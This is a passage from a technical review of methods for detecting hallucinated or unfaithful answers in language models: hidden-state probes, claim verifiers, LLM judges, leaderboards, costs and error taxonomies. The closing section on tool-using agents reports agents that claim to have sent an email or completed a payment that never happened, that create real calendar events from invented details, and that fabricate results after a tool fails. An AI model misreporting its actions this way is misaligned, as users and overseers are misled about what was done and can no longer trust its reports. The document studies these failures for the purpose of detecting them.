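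That is probably true, but the comparison favors the probe, which had learned from thousands of labelled examples in the same format as the test, while the observer got one untuned prompt. A fairer comparison is with a detector that learned from the same labels but reads only text. The best one tested scored 0.864, and the best probe scored 0.030 higher.

A high score on RAGTruth also doesn't show that a probe detects contradictions, because RAGTruth's labels group contradictions with additions. If contradictions were 10% of the bad responses, a probe that scored 0.5 on them and 0.93 on the rest would have an overall AUROC of 0.887, which is within the published range. The ContraTales stories are better evidence that a model reading a text represents contradictions, though they suggest it does so only partly.

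Both studies leave open whether the model that wrote the answer had the same information. In principle it could, because a language model computes the same hidden states for identical text whether it is writing or reading, apart from small rounding differences. If Llama-2-7B writes "1998", a second copy of Llama-2-7B reading the same text would compute the same hidden state at that token. The writing model computes this state only after it has picked "1998", so the state could help a detector flag the claim but can't change the choice. Rathmayr and colleagues did not probe any writing model's own states, so we don't know whether those states would have worked better or worse than the observer's.

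### Splitting an answer into claims

A verifier takes a document and a claim and reports whether the document supports the claim. Most systems built around one work through these steps:

1. Split the answer into claims. "Google was founded in 1998 by Larry Page and Sergey Brin. It went public in 2004" contains three: the year, the founders and the flotation.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "It" with "Google".
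3. Find the passages most likely to bear on each claim.
4. Give every pair of passage and claim a score for support, often between 0 and 1.
5. Combine the scores. A claim takes its highest score from any passage, and the answer passes only if every claim is above a cut-off.

Suppose the year in the filing is 2001, and the claim about 1998 scores 0.1 on one passage and 0.2 on another. The claim gets the higher score, 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, the whole answer fails even if the other two claims score 0.9, and the user can see which claim caused the failure.

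If every claim must pass, longer faithful answers are more likely to be wrongly rejected. If a verifier correctly accepts 95% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent, a faithful answer with 30 claims passes only about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰).

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) describes a small verifier for the fourth step. Its best version has 770 million weights and was trained partly on documents written by GPT-4. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when read together, then worked them into a document. Leaving out one of the sentences produced a second document that no longer supported the claim. The researchers also had GPT-4 summarise parts of real documents, then removed sentences from the documents one at a time to see which facts in the summaries were no longer supported.

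This design should discourage a verifier from relying on memory. The same claim appears with documents that support it and with documents that don't, so knowing whether the claim is true doesn't reveal the label. The design is less suited to teaching a verifier to detect contradictions, because the unsupported documents mostly lack a piece of evidence for the claim rather than contradict it. Tang and colleagues also merge "contradicted" and "not mentioned" into one label, explaining that contradictions were rare in their benchmark.

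That benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, combines ten human-labeled datasets. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected, so guessing gives 50%. MiniCheck scored 74.7% and GPT-4 75.3%. The 13,000 checks cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

Splitting sentences into smaller claims required many more checks for little or no gain in accuracy. Each sentence typically contained two to four facts, so the number of checks rose by the same factor. GPT-4's accuracy rose by 0.3 points and MiniCheck's fell by 1.4. Rewriting claims to stand alone didn't help on this benchmark either, though the researchers expect it to matter when a system has to search for the evidence.

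On RAGTruth, Rathmayr and colleagues got an AUROC of only 0.663 from MiniCheck. MiniCheck was trained on single sentences, but they seem to have given it whole responses, so the score may understate its ability. The result still shows that a verifier can perform poorly when a product gives it text in a different form from its training data.

### Marking the unsupported words

Another kind of checker marks the unsupported words in an answer instead of judging each claim. In *LettuceDetect*, Kovács and Recski (2025) trained a model with 396 million weights on RAGTruth to label each token of an answer as supported or not. The model is an encoder, a type of transformer in which every token can draw on the text both before and after it. The software joins neighbouring tokens that score above 0.5 for being unsupported into a span.

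Such a detector must find errors even when every word in the faulty phrase appears in the source. In one RAGTruth example, the source says that the third quartile separates the lowest 75% of the data, or the highest 25%, but the answer says the highest 75%.

These are F1 scores, in percent, for deciding whether a response contains any error:

| Method | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summaries |
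|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 45.6 | 78.3 | 47.6 |
| LettuceDetect | 70.2 | 88.5 | 59.7 |
| RAG-HAT | 74.8 | 91.6 | 67.6 |

(RAG-HAT is a larger model, with 8 billion weights, that other researchers trained for this task. GPT-4 Turbo's published precision and recall on question answering imply 48.6, not 45.6.)

GPT-4 Turbo must have flagged every data-to-text response as containing an error. Its recall was 100%, and its precision was 64.3%, which is the share of those responses that contain errors. Its F1 score of 78.3 therefore doesn't show that it can tell correct responses from incorrect ones.

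LettuceDetect and the observer probe make different mistakes. In Rathmayr and colleagues' tests, the two were close on question answering, LettuceDetect was slightly better on data-to-text writing, and the largest observer's probe was much better on summaries (0.838 against 0.746). A weighted average of the two scores did better than either alone, with a pooled AUROC of 0.924, though this figure has the same pooling problem. Its mean AUROC across the three tasks was 0.901.

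In July 2026 the LettuceDetect team published a successor in *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026). They trained a 2-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model to write out the unsupported parts of an answer and name the kind of error. The model accepts up to 32,768 tokens and covers code and structured documents as well as prose. Its F1 on whole RAGTruth responses was 81.8%, slightly below RAG-HAT's overall 83.9%.

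Finding the exact words that are wrong is harder. The detector's F1, measured by the overlap between the characters it marked and the characters that were actually wrong, was 0.817 on Wikipedia material, where a language model had planted the errors, and 0.574 on RAGTruth, where the errors are natural. The datasets differ in other ways, but the gap is a reason to distrust high scores on planted errors, as are CH-Wang and colleagues' results.

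### Asking a language model to judge

A product can also ask a strong general model whether the document supports the answer. This requires no training data, and the judge can explain its verdict. Kovács and colleagues found that such judges did reasonably well on documents. The overlap score for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was 0.602 on research papers, compared with 0.749 for their trained detector, 0.658 on Wikipedia, compared with 0.817, and 0.666 on software manuals, compared with 0.866.

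The judges did poorly on code. The test gave a checker a developer's request, the relevant files and a proposed fix. Half the fixes contained a planted error, so flagging every fix would give an F1 of 0.67. MiniCheck's 7-billion-weight version scored the same, with a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50. Two other specialised checkers, Granite Guardian and the open version of HHEM, scored 0.66 and 0.63. The best general judge scored 0.70, and the trained detector scored 0.835.

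The judges mostly flagged correct new code as unsupported because it wasn't in the files. A fix has to contain new code, so "supported" in this task means the change follows from the request and the existing program. Explaining this in the prompt raised one judge's precision on the marked characters only from 0.11 to 0.13. The trained detector had an advantage because it learned from errors planted by the same procedure, but the judges failed because they misunderstood what counts as evidence.

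Examples can teach a judge what counts as an error. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) developed FaithJudge, which shows the judge several other responses to the same source, with errors marked by people, before it judges a new response. They tested it on FaithBench, a set of human-labelled summaries from ten models, chosen largely because existing detectors disagreed about them. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), FaithJudge agreed with people much more often than did judges given no examples or detectors trained for the task.

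This is a good way to compare models on a fixed set of documents. It is much less practical for a product, because a customer's new contract doesn't come with marked summaries.

### What the leaderboards measure

Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection, relaunched its public leaderboard in November 2025. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, with instructions to use only the passage and not its own knowledge. Vectara's detector, HHEM, then scores each summary, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Some of the launch results were:

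| Model | Summaries flagged |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% |
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1 | Over 10% each |

These models are a year old and newer ones have surpassed them, but it is still interesting that the strongest reasoning models of the time did worse than a small, cheap one. A model that reasons more may add more of its own inferences, which the instructions forbid.

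The detector could also be part of the cause, because the share of summaries it flags includes both real errors and false alarms. If 4% of a model's summaries are bad, and HHEM catches 70% of those and wrongly flags 8% of the good ones, the leaderboard will show 0.04 × 0.70 + 0.96 × 0.08, or 10.5%. If another model has the same error rate but a plainer style, and HHEM wrongly flags only 1% of its good summaries, the leaderboard will show 3.8%. There is no evidence that style makes this much difference in practice. But the FaithJudge poster lists HHEM among the detectors that struggled on FaithBench, and a commercial version of HHEM still produces the leaderboard's scores.

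Vectara also reports higher rates for longer and more technical articles. Longer articles allow longer summaries, since the limit is 20% of the original length. If each sentence has a 1% chance of an error, a five-sentence summary has a 5% chance of at least one error, and a 30-sentence summary has a 26% chance. HHEM may also make more mistakes on long texts, and these effects can't be separated using the published rates alone.

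### Where checking goes wrong

A checker with a limit of 4,096 tokens, like the original LettuceDetect, can't process a 100-page filing at once. The software has to split the filing and search for relevant passages, and that search can miss the one sentence needed to check the answer. The newer detector's limit of 32,768 tokens helps, but Kovács and colleagues don't report how its accuracy changes with length.

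Dividing the document also makes inference harder. In Joren and colleagues' example, the claim that Ali lives in France depends on two facts, that Ali lives in Paris and that there is a train from Paris to Marseille. If these facts are in different passages, neither supports the claim on its own. The claim might score 0.3 on one passage and 0.2 on the other, and a rule that takes the highest score would reject a faithful answer. Tang and colleagues suggest joining the documents before scoring, but their datasets did not require it, so they could not show how well MiniCheck handles spread-out evidence.

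The same rule hides conflicts between sources. If one filing gives the year as 2001 and another gives it as 1998, either answer passes because a passage supports it, and the user never learns that the sources disagree. To catch this, a system has to search for passages that oppose a claim as well as passages that support it, so its verifier must distinguish "contradicted" from "not mentioned", which MiniCheck combines under a single "unsupported" label.

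People don't always agree on what a document supports. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a guest on a news programme responds to the airlines' excuses with "Weather, I understand" and then tells them to sort out their labour problems. According to a summary, experts disagree with the airlines about both. The researchers label this unsupported because the guest accepts the point about weather, but a reader has to infer that from three words. On ExpertQA, a dataset of specialists' questions, no checker they compared, including GPT-4, exceeded 60% balanced accuracy. The scores don't show whether the claims are unusually hard to check or the labels are unreliable.

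Labels for planted errors can still need correcting, though they should be clearer because the researchers know what they changed. When Kovács and colleagues reviewed 2,038 code examples, they redrew the boundaries of 235 errors, removed 23 invalid errors and dropped 23 examples entirely. They reviewed only the code test set in this way.

What a checker learned in training can also distort its grading. GPT-4o marked down an answer for repeating a dangerous passage about toothache, and a judge that learned the year 1998 might accept that year even though the filing gives 2001. None of the checkers here has been tested directly for this. Such a test would use well-known facts and documents altered to contradict them. It would compare how often the checker accepts a true answer that contradicts the document with how often it accepts a false answer that is equally unsupported. A large difference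 would mean that the checker was partly grading whether answers are true, not just whether the document supports them.

### What a check costs

A probe on the writing model takes the least compute because the hidden states already exist. An observer has to process all the text again, and a verifier may have to process it many times.

| Check | Extra work | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the writing model | One weighted sum per token | Under 0.5 ms for a similar sum |
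| LettuceDetect | One pass through a small model | 53–81 ms per answer |
| Observer probe | One pass through a model with 3–14 billion weights | 60–198 ms per answer |
| MiniCheck | One pass per claim and passage | About $0.00002 per check |
| GPT-4 as verifier | One call per claim and passage | About $0.008 per check |
| Semantic entropy | Several more answers | 5–10 times the cost of one answer |

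(The times are from Rathmayr and colleagues, on one type of graphics processor. The costs per check are Tang and colleagues' 2024 totals divided by 13,000.)

The number of checks matters more than the price of each. Tang and colleagues cite biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 separate facts. Checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 calls, whatever the model's price. At the average cost above, that is $1.07 to $1.69 per biography with GPT-4 and less than half a cent with MiniCheck, though model prices have changed since 2024.

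A probe on the writing model can also stop an answer partway through, as Obeso and colleagues' probe did, whereas most checkers run only after at least one sentence is finished. But such a probe needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have, while an observer or a verifier needs only the text.

Running a cheap detector on every answer and sending only the uncertain cases to a second detector can save money. Rathmayr and colleagues tested this by passing LettuceDetect's uncertain cases to the observer probe. The ranking improved, but the best F1 fell by 0.026 to 0.042 compared with LettuceDetect alone, because the two detectors' scores are on different scales and no single cut-off suits both. Averaging the two scores worked better, but it requires running both detectors on every answer.

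## Can a detector tell which kind of error it has found?

Software can't choose the right response from a warning that an answer is probably wrong, because the response depends on the kind of error. If the model never learned when a company was founded, the software should search for a document or have the model decline to answer. If a filing in the context gives 2001 but the model answered 1998 from memory, the software should have the model reread the filing and answer again. Another search wouldn't help because the model already had the right document.

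Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, tested whether one remedy works for different kinds of closed-book error. As in *HACK*, they counted a fact as known if the model answered correctly in all six attempts, and as unknown if it never did. They used altered prompts, such as one with false worked examples, to produce errors on known facts. Telling the model to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected 9–51% of the errors on known facts but only about 1–3% of those on unknown facts.

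A linear classifier on the hidden states could partly separate the two kinds of error from each other and from correct answers. It was 60–70% accurate for the prompts with false examples and about 50% for the others, compared with 33% for guessing. Using this classifier to choose a remedy in a product would often lead to the wrong one.

*Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) chooses a repair based on the type of failure in systems that search several times before answering. A trained model judges whether the retrieved documents contain enough evidence. If they do, the system keeps them and reasons again from the point where it went wrong. If they don't, it rewrites the search queries or plans a new search. With Qwen3-8B and a standard search-and-reason method, this repaired 21.8% of failed answers, compared with 12.2% for starting again.

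The system only has to diagnose answers that the researchers already know are wrong, which is easier than what would be required in a product. Some repairs also don't involve evidence, because a correct answer in the wrong format counts as a failure and the system can fix it by rewording.

### Did the answer come from the document or from memory?

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to identify an answer's source. Earlier probes of this kind learned from conflicts, where the researchers inferred the source from which answer the model gave. Brink and colleagues instead built a dataset, AttriWiki, in which only one source should be available:

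1. They sampled 20,000 Wikipedia pages, and GPT-4o mini picked up to three names from each passage.
2. They asked the model under test for each name in three ways, without the passage. If any attempt succeeded, they counted the name as known.
3. For a known name, GPT-4o mini removed every mention from the passage, so the model had to use memory. For an unknown name, it left the name in and removed a different one.
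4. It added an unfinished sentence such as "The [description] is called", and the researchers recorded the model's hidden states as it supplied the name.

This gave 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. A linear probe on a weighted blend of layers had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two sources) of 0.91–0.92 at the first token of the answer and 0.94–0.96 at the last token of the name. Classifiers that saw only the passage text scored 0.65–0.68, so the label is partly, but not mostly, predictable from the wording.

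The probe also worked on other datasets, though not equally well:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Unknown facts with a passage that answers the question | 92–99.6% correct |
| Questions with no passage | 96–99.6% correct |
| Known facts with an unrelated passage | 92% labelled "memory" |
| Unrelated passage that happens to contain the answer | 0.72 |
| Passage that contradicts memory | Macro-F1 of 0.77–0.81 |

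The first two tests are less demanding than they look because each contains only one kind of source. The last test is the most relevant to contradictions, and the probe scores lower there than on any other test except the decoy test. It still beats an earlier probe trained on conflicts, which scored 0.64–0.76. The decoy result suggests that the drop may occur because the probe partly detects whether the name is in the prompt. In AttriWiki, the answer appears in the prompt whenever the label is "document" and never when it is "memory".

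Using the wrong source makes errors more likely. When the model knew a fact but the passage was irrelevant, answers that the probe traced to the passage were wrong up to about 70% more often than those it traced to memory. When the model didn't know the fact and the passage supplied it, relying on memory raised errors by about 30%. These are relative increases, so if 20% of answers from the right source were wrong, up to about 34% of answers from the wrong source would be wrong in the first case and about 26% in the second.

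Knowing whether an answer came from the document or from memory doesn't establish whether it is correct. A model can use a filing and still be wrong because it copied the wrong date. It can also recall 1998 from memory and be both right and faithful to the filing, if the filing gives that date. Brink and colleagues found many errors even when the model had used the right source, and they present the probe as one diagnostic tool rather than a complete error detector.

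When the document and the model's memory agree, both give the same text, so researchers can't use the answer to check a source label. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared hidden states with and without a passage and used the difference to predict whether the passage had been in the model's training data, with an AUROC of 0.71–0.95 across nine models. The result shows that earlier exposure to a text affects how a model processes it, but they stress that it doesn't identify the source of any one answer.

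A product could also ask the model where its answer came from. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied what determines the reply. A model stores vectors for the tokens it has processed, and later tokens attend to these vectors. The researchers let four models answer a question, changed some of the stored vectors, and then asked about the source. Removing or replacing the document's vectors never changed the reply, but it changed every time the researchers copied in the question and answer vectors from a run with the same question and answer but a different document.

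The reply therefore depends on a trace left by the original answer, not on rereading the document. It may be useful evidence of what the model did, but it is a poor check on whether the document supports the answer. The reply's accuracy is also unknown, because the researchers kept only runs in which the model had initially reported the expected source. The trace may indicate that a relevant document was available rather than that the model used it.

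### Knowing the facts and still answering wrongly

Besides lacking knowledge or neglecting a document, a model can err by failing to apply facts it has in memory. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with ScientistQA, a set of 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit both, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. For example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. They also asked about the decisive fact separately for each scientist.

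| Model and setting | Wrong answers | Share of those with both facts right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.2% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 78.1% |

In the low-thinking setting, Claude answered both factual questions correctly for about 61% of the questions it got wrong. Knowing the facts still helped, since Claude was wrong on 19% of the questions for which it got both facts right and on 40% of the others.

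Some of the 61% may be lucky guesses. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes the factual questions as having two possible answers, so a guess is right half the time. Claude got exactly one fact right in about 38% of its errors. If it knew one fact and guessed the other in all these cases, the 61% would include roughly as many lucky guesses. Even in that worst case, more than a fifth of the errors would remain unexplained by missing knowledge.

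The remedies worked differently from what the labels suggest. With both scientists' profiles in the prompt, Claude's 699 errors fell to 5, and six of the eight settings tested produced no errors. Supplying a document therefore helped even when the model already knew the facts. Claude also did much better with more thinking, but Gemini's error rate rose slightly, from 2.5% to 3.2%.

### Four kinds of error and the detectors that suit them

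Tong and colleagues sort wrong answers into four kinds. They test whether the model can supply the underlying fact by itself, then have it answer the original prompt six more times. On ScientistQA and TriviaQA, the rules are:

| Kind of error | Probability of the right answer when tested alone | Wrong answers out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | Below 0.25 | Any number |
| Knowledge deficit | 0.25–0.75 | Any number |
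| Context distraction | Above 0.75 | 5 or 6 |
| Unstable inference | Above 0.75 | 2 to 4 |

"Context distraction" means that something in the prompt misleads a model that knows the answer. In one example, a model must decide whether a description fits Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. The description mentions Warner Bros. Records, which fits both, and says the person did not play with the All-Stars, which excludes Clapton. The model picks Clapton anyway, perhaps because it associates him more strongly with the label. The misleading cue is in the question, and there is no document for the answer to contradict.

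The label "context distraction" can apply to an answer that is faithful to the document. Suppose a model knows that Google was founded in 1998, reads a filing that gives 2001, and answers 2001. These rules compare the answer with the truth, so they would class 2001 as context distraction if the model kept repeating it. They would count 1998 as correct, even though it contradicts the filing.

Tong and colleagues developed a method called keyword perturbation to detect errors caused by misleading cues. The method blanks out each important phrase in the prompt and measures how much the model's preference between its answer and a rival answer changes. It then removes an influential phrase and repeats the test on the remaining ones. If "Warner Bros. Records" was misleading the model, removing it should shift the preference towards Stewart. If the original answer was correct, removing the phrase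 that supported it should mostly leave the model without a clear preference. A classifier learns to tell these two patterns apart.

These are the AUROC results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Detector | ScientistQA, known facts | ScientistQA, all | TriviaQA | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Reading (DROP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword perturbation | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| SAPLMA | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
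| SelfCheckGPT | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| MiniCheck, contrastive | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

(SelfCheckGPT measures how far other sampled answers contradict the one given.)

On questions with known facts, semantic entropy is close to guessing, as we would expect if the model keeps repeating the same wrong name. MiniCheck does slightly better than keyword perturbation, but on ScientistQA it also receives the scientists' full profiles, which are enough to determine the answer. MiniCheck is close to guessing on arithmetic, where the answer requires a calculation rather than a supporting sentence. It does little better on DROP, which has passages but often asks for sums or differences. Evidently, the verifier needs both a document and the ability to reason from it to the answer.

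Keyword perturbation has an advantage on ScientistQA because every question includes the rival answer. For an open question, a product would have to generate one, as a language model did in the experiments on GSM8K and DROP. The method also needs many runs of the model per question, though quicker ways of choosing the phrases lost little accuracy.

Tong and colleagues argue that each detector does best where its matching kind of error is common. The ScientistQA results fit this claim, since context distraction makes up 57% of the errors on known facts but 35% of all errors, and keyword perturbation scores lower on the full set. But keyword perturbation gets its highest score on TriviaQA, which doesn't fit, because only 11% of the errors there are context distraction and 85% are wrong knowledge or a knowledge deficit. Testing the claim properly would require each detector's AUROC on each kind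 of error, but the researchers report it only for whole benchmarks.

The labels are also uncertain. The finer probability test classed 15% of the ScientistQA errors on supposedly known facts as knowledge deficits. The sorting procedure can't run in a product, because it starts from answers already known to be wrong and needs the correct answer to test the model's knowledge. Tong and colleagues say the labels are for analysis after the fact, not for sending questions to different detectors.

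### Separating memory and context inside the model

Bu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *DUD*, presented at the ACL conference, try to separate uncertainty about memory from uncertainty about context. They treat attention as the part of the model that handles context and feed-forward layers as the part that stores facts. Their method runs the model normally, then again with random noise added to the input. In further noisy runs, it restores the normal output of one attention or feed-forward component at a time. Each component's score is

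S = (P_restored − P_noisy) ÷ (P_normal − P_noisy),

where P is the probability of the answer's tokens. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 normally, 0.3 with noise and 0.2 after the restoration, S is −0.17. Most scores are negative, presumably because one clean component clashes with the noisy ones around it. Wrong answers tend to have more negative scores. A small neural network combines the scores from all layers to predict whether an answer is wrong.

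On SQuAD, where each question has a passage, the researchers sorted Llama's answers by whether the scores at layer 24 were unusual:

| Unusual scores | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.8% |
| Attention only | 28.0% |
| Feed-forward only | 61.7% |
| Both | 72.0% |

Bu and colleagues call the middle groups "context deviant" and "memory deviant", but they didn't check whether the errors in those groups actually came from misreading the passage or from relying on memory. Their other results suggest that the two sets of scores aren't specialised in this way. On TriviaQA, which they ran without passages, attention scores alone and feed-forward scores alone each had an AUROC of 0.74. On SQuAD, attention scores had 0.83 and feed-forward scores 0.85. If attention scores measured only trouble using a passage, they should have done much worse without one.

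As a general error detector, the method outperformed every alternative tested on all three models, with an AUROC of 0.80–0.95. It also transferred well from TriviaQA to SQuAD, scoring 0.87, close to the 0.90 it reached when trained on SQuAD itself. However, SQuAD's passages are accurate, so a wrong answer is usually also an unfaithful one, and the test can't show which of the two the method detects. The result therefore may not conflict with the poor transfer of other closed-book probes to questions with documents.

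The labels may also favour it. An answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. By the usual formula, "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29 against the reference "Paris". The cut-off was 0.5, so this correct answer would be marked wrong. A detector could therefore score better by recognising long answers. The researchers tried other cut-offs and measures, but one of the measures was exact matching, which penalises long answers even more.

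### Does combining detectors help?

If detectors miss different errors, using several together should catch more. The evidence is mixed:

| Combination | Test | Change from the best single detector |
|---|---|---|
| Observer probe and LettuceDetect | RAGTruth | +0.030 |
| Keyword perturbation and SelfCheckGPT | GSM8K | +0.038 |
| Keyword perturbation and SelfCheckGPT | ScientistQA | No gain |
| Four hidden-state methods | HaluBench | +0.041 |
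| Four hidden-state methods | TruthfulQA | −0.031 |
| Four hidden-state methods | RAGTruth | −0.062 |

The observer probe and LettuceDetect are both good detectors, and they make different mistakes. Rathmayr and colleagues found that averaging their scores gave more reliable probabilities of error. The typical gap between the predicted and actual frequency of errors was 0.101 for LettuceDetect, 0.073 for the probe and 0.037 for the averaged scores.

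Hussain and Kantarcioglu combined methods that all used the same hidden states. They conclude that combining weak methods mostly adds noise. The ScientistQA result fits that explanation, since SelfCheckGPT is weak there, scoring only 0.58.

A blended score still doesn't identify the kind of error. If a doubt signal gives an answer 0.9 and a verifier gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, the same as when the scores are reversed. Keeping the scores separate is more informative. If a verifier rejects an answer and a source probe traces it to the model's memory, the model should reread the document. If the verifier rejects it but the probe traces it to the document, the model may have copied the wrong detail, and the software could point it to the right passage. None of these studies tested such a system.

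### A test that crosses facts with documents

Such a test should vary the model's knowledge independently of the document's content. Researchers could first question the model without documents and keep only the facts it always or never gets right. They would then test it on each fact with a true document, with an altered one, and with no document. The true document agrees with the model's memory of a known fact and the altered one conflicts with it, but the model may have no settled memory of an unknown fact.

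The table gives the AUROC that each type of detector should have if the explanations so far are right. With a document, an error is an answer that the document doesn't support. Without one, it is a false answer. These are predictions, not results:

| Fact | Document | Typical error | Doubt signal | Probe for truth | Source probe | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | True | Copies the wrong date | Moderate | High | 0.5 or lower | High |
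| Known | Altered | Gives the remembered date | About 0.5 | Below 0.5 | High | High |
| Known | None | Slips despite knowing | Moderate | Fairly high | About 0.5 | Can't run |
| Unknown | True | Guesses | High | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Unknown | Altered | Guesses | High | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Unknown | None | Guesses | High | High | About 0.5 | Can't run |

(The source probe treats "memory" as a sign of error. The last row compares guesses with correct answers on known facts, because a model rarely guesses correctly.)

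The clearest way to tell detectors of false answers from detectors of unfaithful ones is to test them on facts the model knows, using documents altered to contradict those facts. If a filing is changed to say 2001 when the true year is 1998, and the model always answers with one of those years, every faithful answer is false and every unfaithful one is true. A probe that detects false answers with an AUROC of 0.85 would then have an AUROC of exactly 0.15 for unfaithful answers. Averaging the probe's results over all six rows would hide this reversal.

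When the model doesn't know a fact, a detector should give about the same score with true and altered documents, because the model can't distinguish them. If the scores differ, the detector is probably picking up traces of the editing. A similar test for verifiers would use altered documents and compare performance on known and unknown facts. If a verifier does worse on the known facts, its memory may be influencing its verdict.

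The predictions for unknown facts assume that the model's guesses vary. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) separates errors of this kind from "stubborn" ones, where the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Stubborn errors need separate rows because doubt signals should miss them, and because the true document conflicts with the model's memory for those facts.

The test would also need many questions, because Qwen3-8B usually follows the passage. At most 12% of its answers on NQ-Swap and 2% on ConflictQA could contradict the passage from memory. Collecting 100 such answers would take at least 830 questions like those in NQ-Swap, or at least 5,000 like those in ConflictQA.

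## What changes when the context is a record of tool calls?

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It writes a tool call, which is structured text containing a tool's name and arguments. Software runs the tool and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the whole context and writes either another call or a final report to the user. The context includes the user's requests, a list of available tools, the results of earlier calls and the agent's own earlier text.

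Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight from Melbourne to Sydney and email the details to a colleague. The agent can depart from its context at every stage:

| Stage | What the context contains | What the agent does | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | A tool named trip_reservation | Calls book_flight, which isn't on the list | Contradiction |
| Filling in arguments | No travel date | Enters 26 March | Addition |
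| Reading the result | "Payment pending" | Treats the flight as booked | Contradiction |
| Reporting | No call to an email tool | Reports that it sent the email | Contradiction |

The invented date is an addition because the user never gave one. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) counts such a value as a hallucination even if the guess is right, so its standard is faithfulness rather than truth.

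If an agent says it sent an email but the complete record of its tool calls contains no call to an email tool, the claim contradicts the record. A news article is different because it doesn't cover everything that happened, so someone may have sent an email that the article doesn't mention. The list of tools is also complete, so a tool that isn't on it is not available.

Ordinary software can catch some of these errors, such as a tool name that isn't on the list or a date in the wrong format. It can't tell that 26 March was a guess, or that the agent misread "pending". A wrong call can also do damage before anyone reads the final answer, for instance by buying a ticket for the wrong day.

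### How an early error becomes evidence

Suppose the agent writes "The flight is booked" although the payment never went through. That sentence is then part of the context for every later step. If the agent adds the flight to a calendar, the calendar tool will correctly return "event created". The final report, "Your flight is booked and in your calendar", will then agree with two entries in the record.

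*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a real run in which the agent clicked a Pay button and reported seeing a message that the payment was complete, though no such message appeared in the tool's output. After another click, the agent reported seeing the reservation details, but the browser still showed the payment page. The agent then created real calendar events from details that no tool had returned.

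A verifier that treated the whole record as its document could accept the final report in such a case, because the agent's own words support it. A safer check would compare claims only with the user's messages and the tool results. It would also have to discount results that repeat what the agent entered, such as the calendar event.

Later steps can be carried out correctly and still pass on an earlier error. In an example from *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent matches the labels X, Y and Z to the wrong regions in its first step, then uses those matches in a Python program and gets the wrong final answer. *AgentHallu* defines the responsible step as the earliest one that, if corrected, would make the final answer right once the remaining steps were rerun. In this example, that is the first step, no matter how many later steps repeat the mistake.

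A record can also be false because a tool returned false content. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) alters the relevant part of what a web search, a second model or a code-running tool returns. Its adoption rate is how often the agent uses the altered content in its final answer. Its override rate is how often the altered result changes an answer that the agent first got right without a tool. An agent that adopts the false content agrees with its context but is wrong about the world, so these rates measure misplaced trust in tools, not contradictions. Labelling results with their source and reliability modestly reduced adoption.

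Sometimes the record doesn't show that a tool call failed. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed gave a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for not giving one, in 10–25% of cases, varying with the prompt. Whether they did so depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response marked the call as failed. When it did, the agents reported the failure honestly. Adding one sentence naming a failure state to the prompt cut dishonest replies roughly tenfold, so some invented results are easier to prevent than to detect.

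### When the tool list conflicts with habit

A model's memory includes habits about tools as well as facts. A model that has seen many programs with a function named send_email may call that name even when the list offers the same function as msg_dispatch. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested this on about 1,000 requests from two public datasets. They altered the correct tool, or added similar ones beside it, and always left a valid solution on the list. These are the error rates, in percent:

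| Change | Example | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | send_email | 22.7 | 8.6 | 3.9 |
| New tool name | msg_dispatch | 50.4 | 31.4 | 19.6 |
| New description | Technical wording about SMTP | 31.5 | 14.6 | 9.1 |
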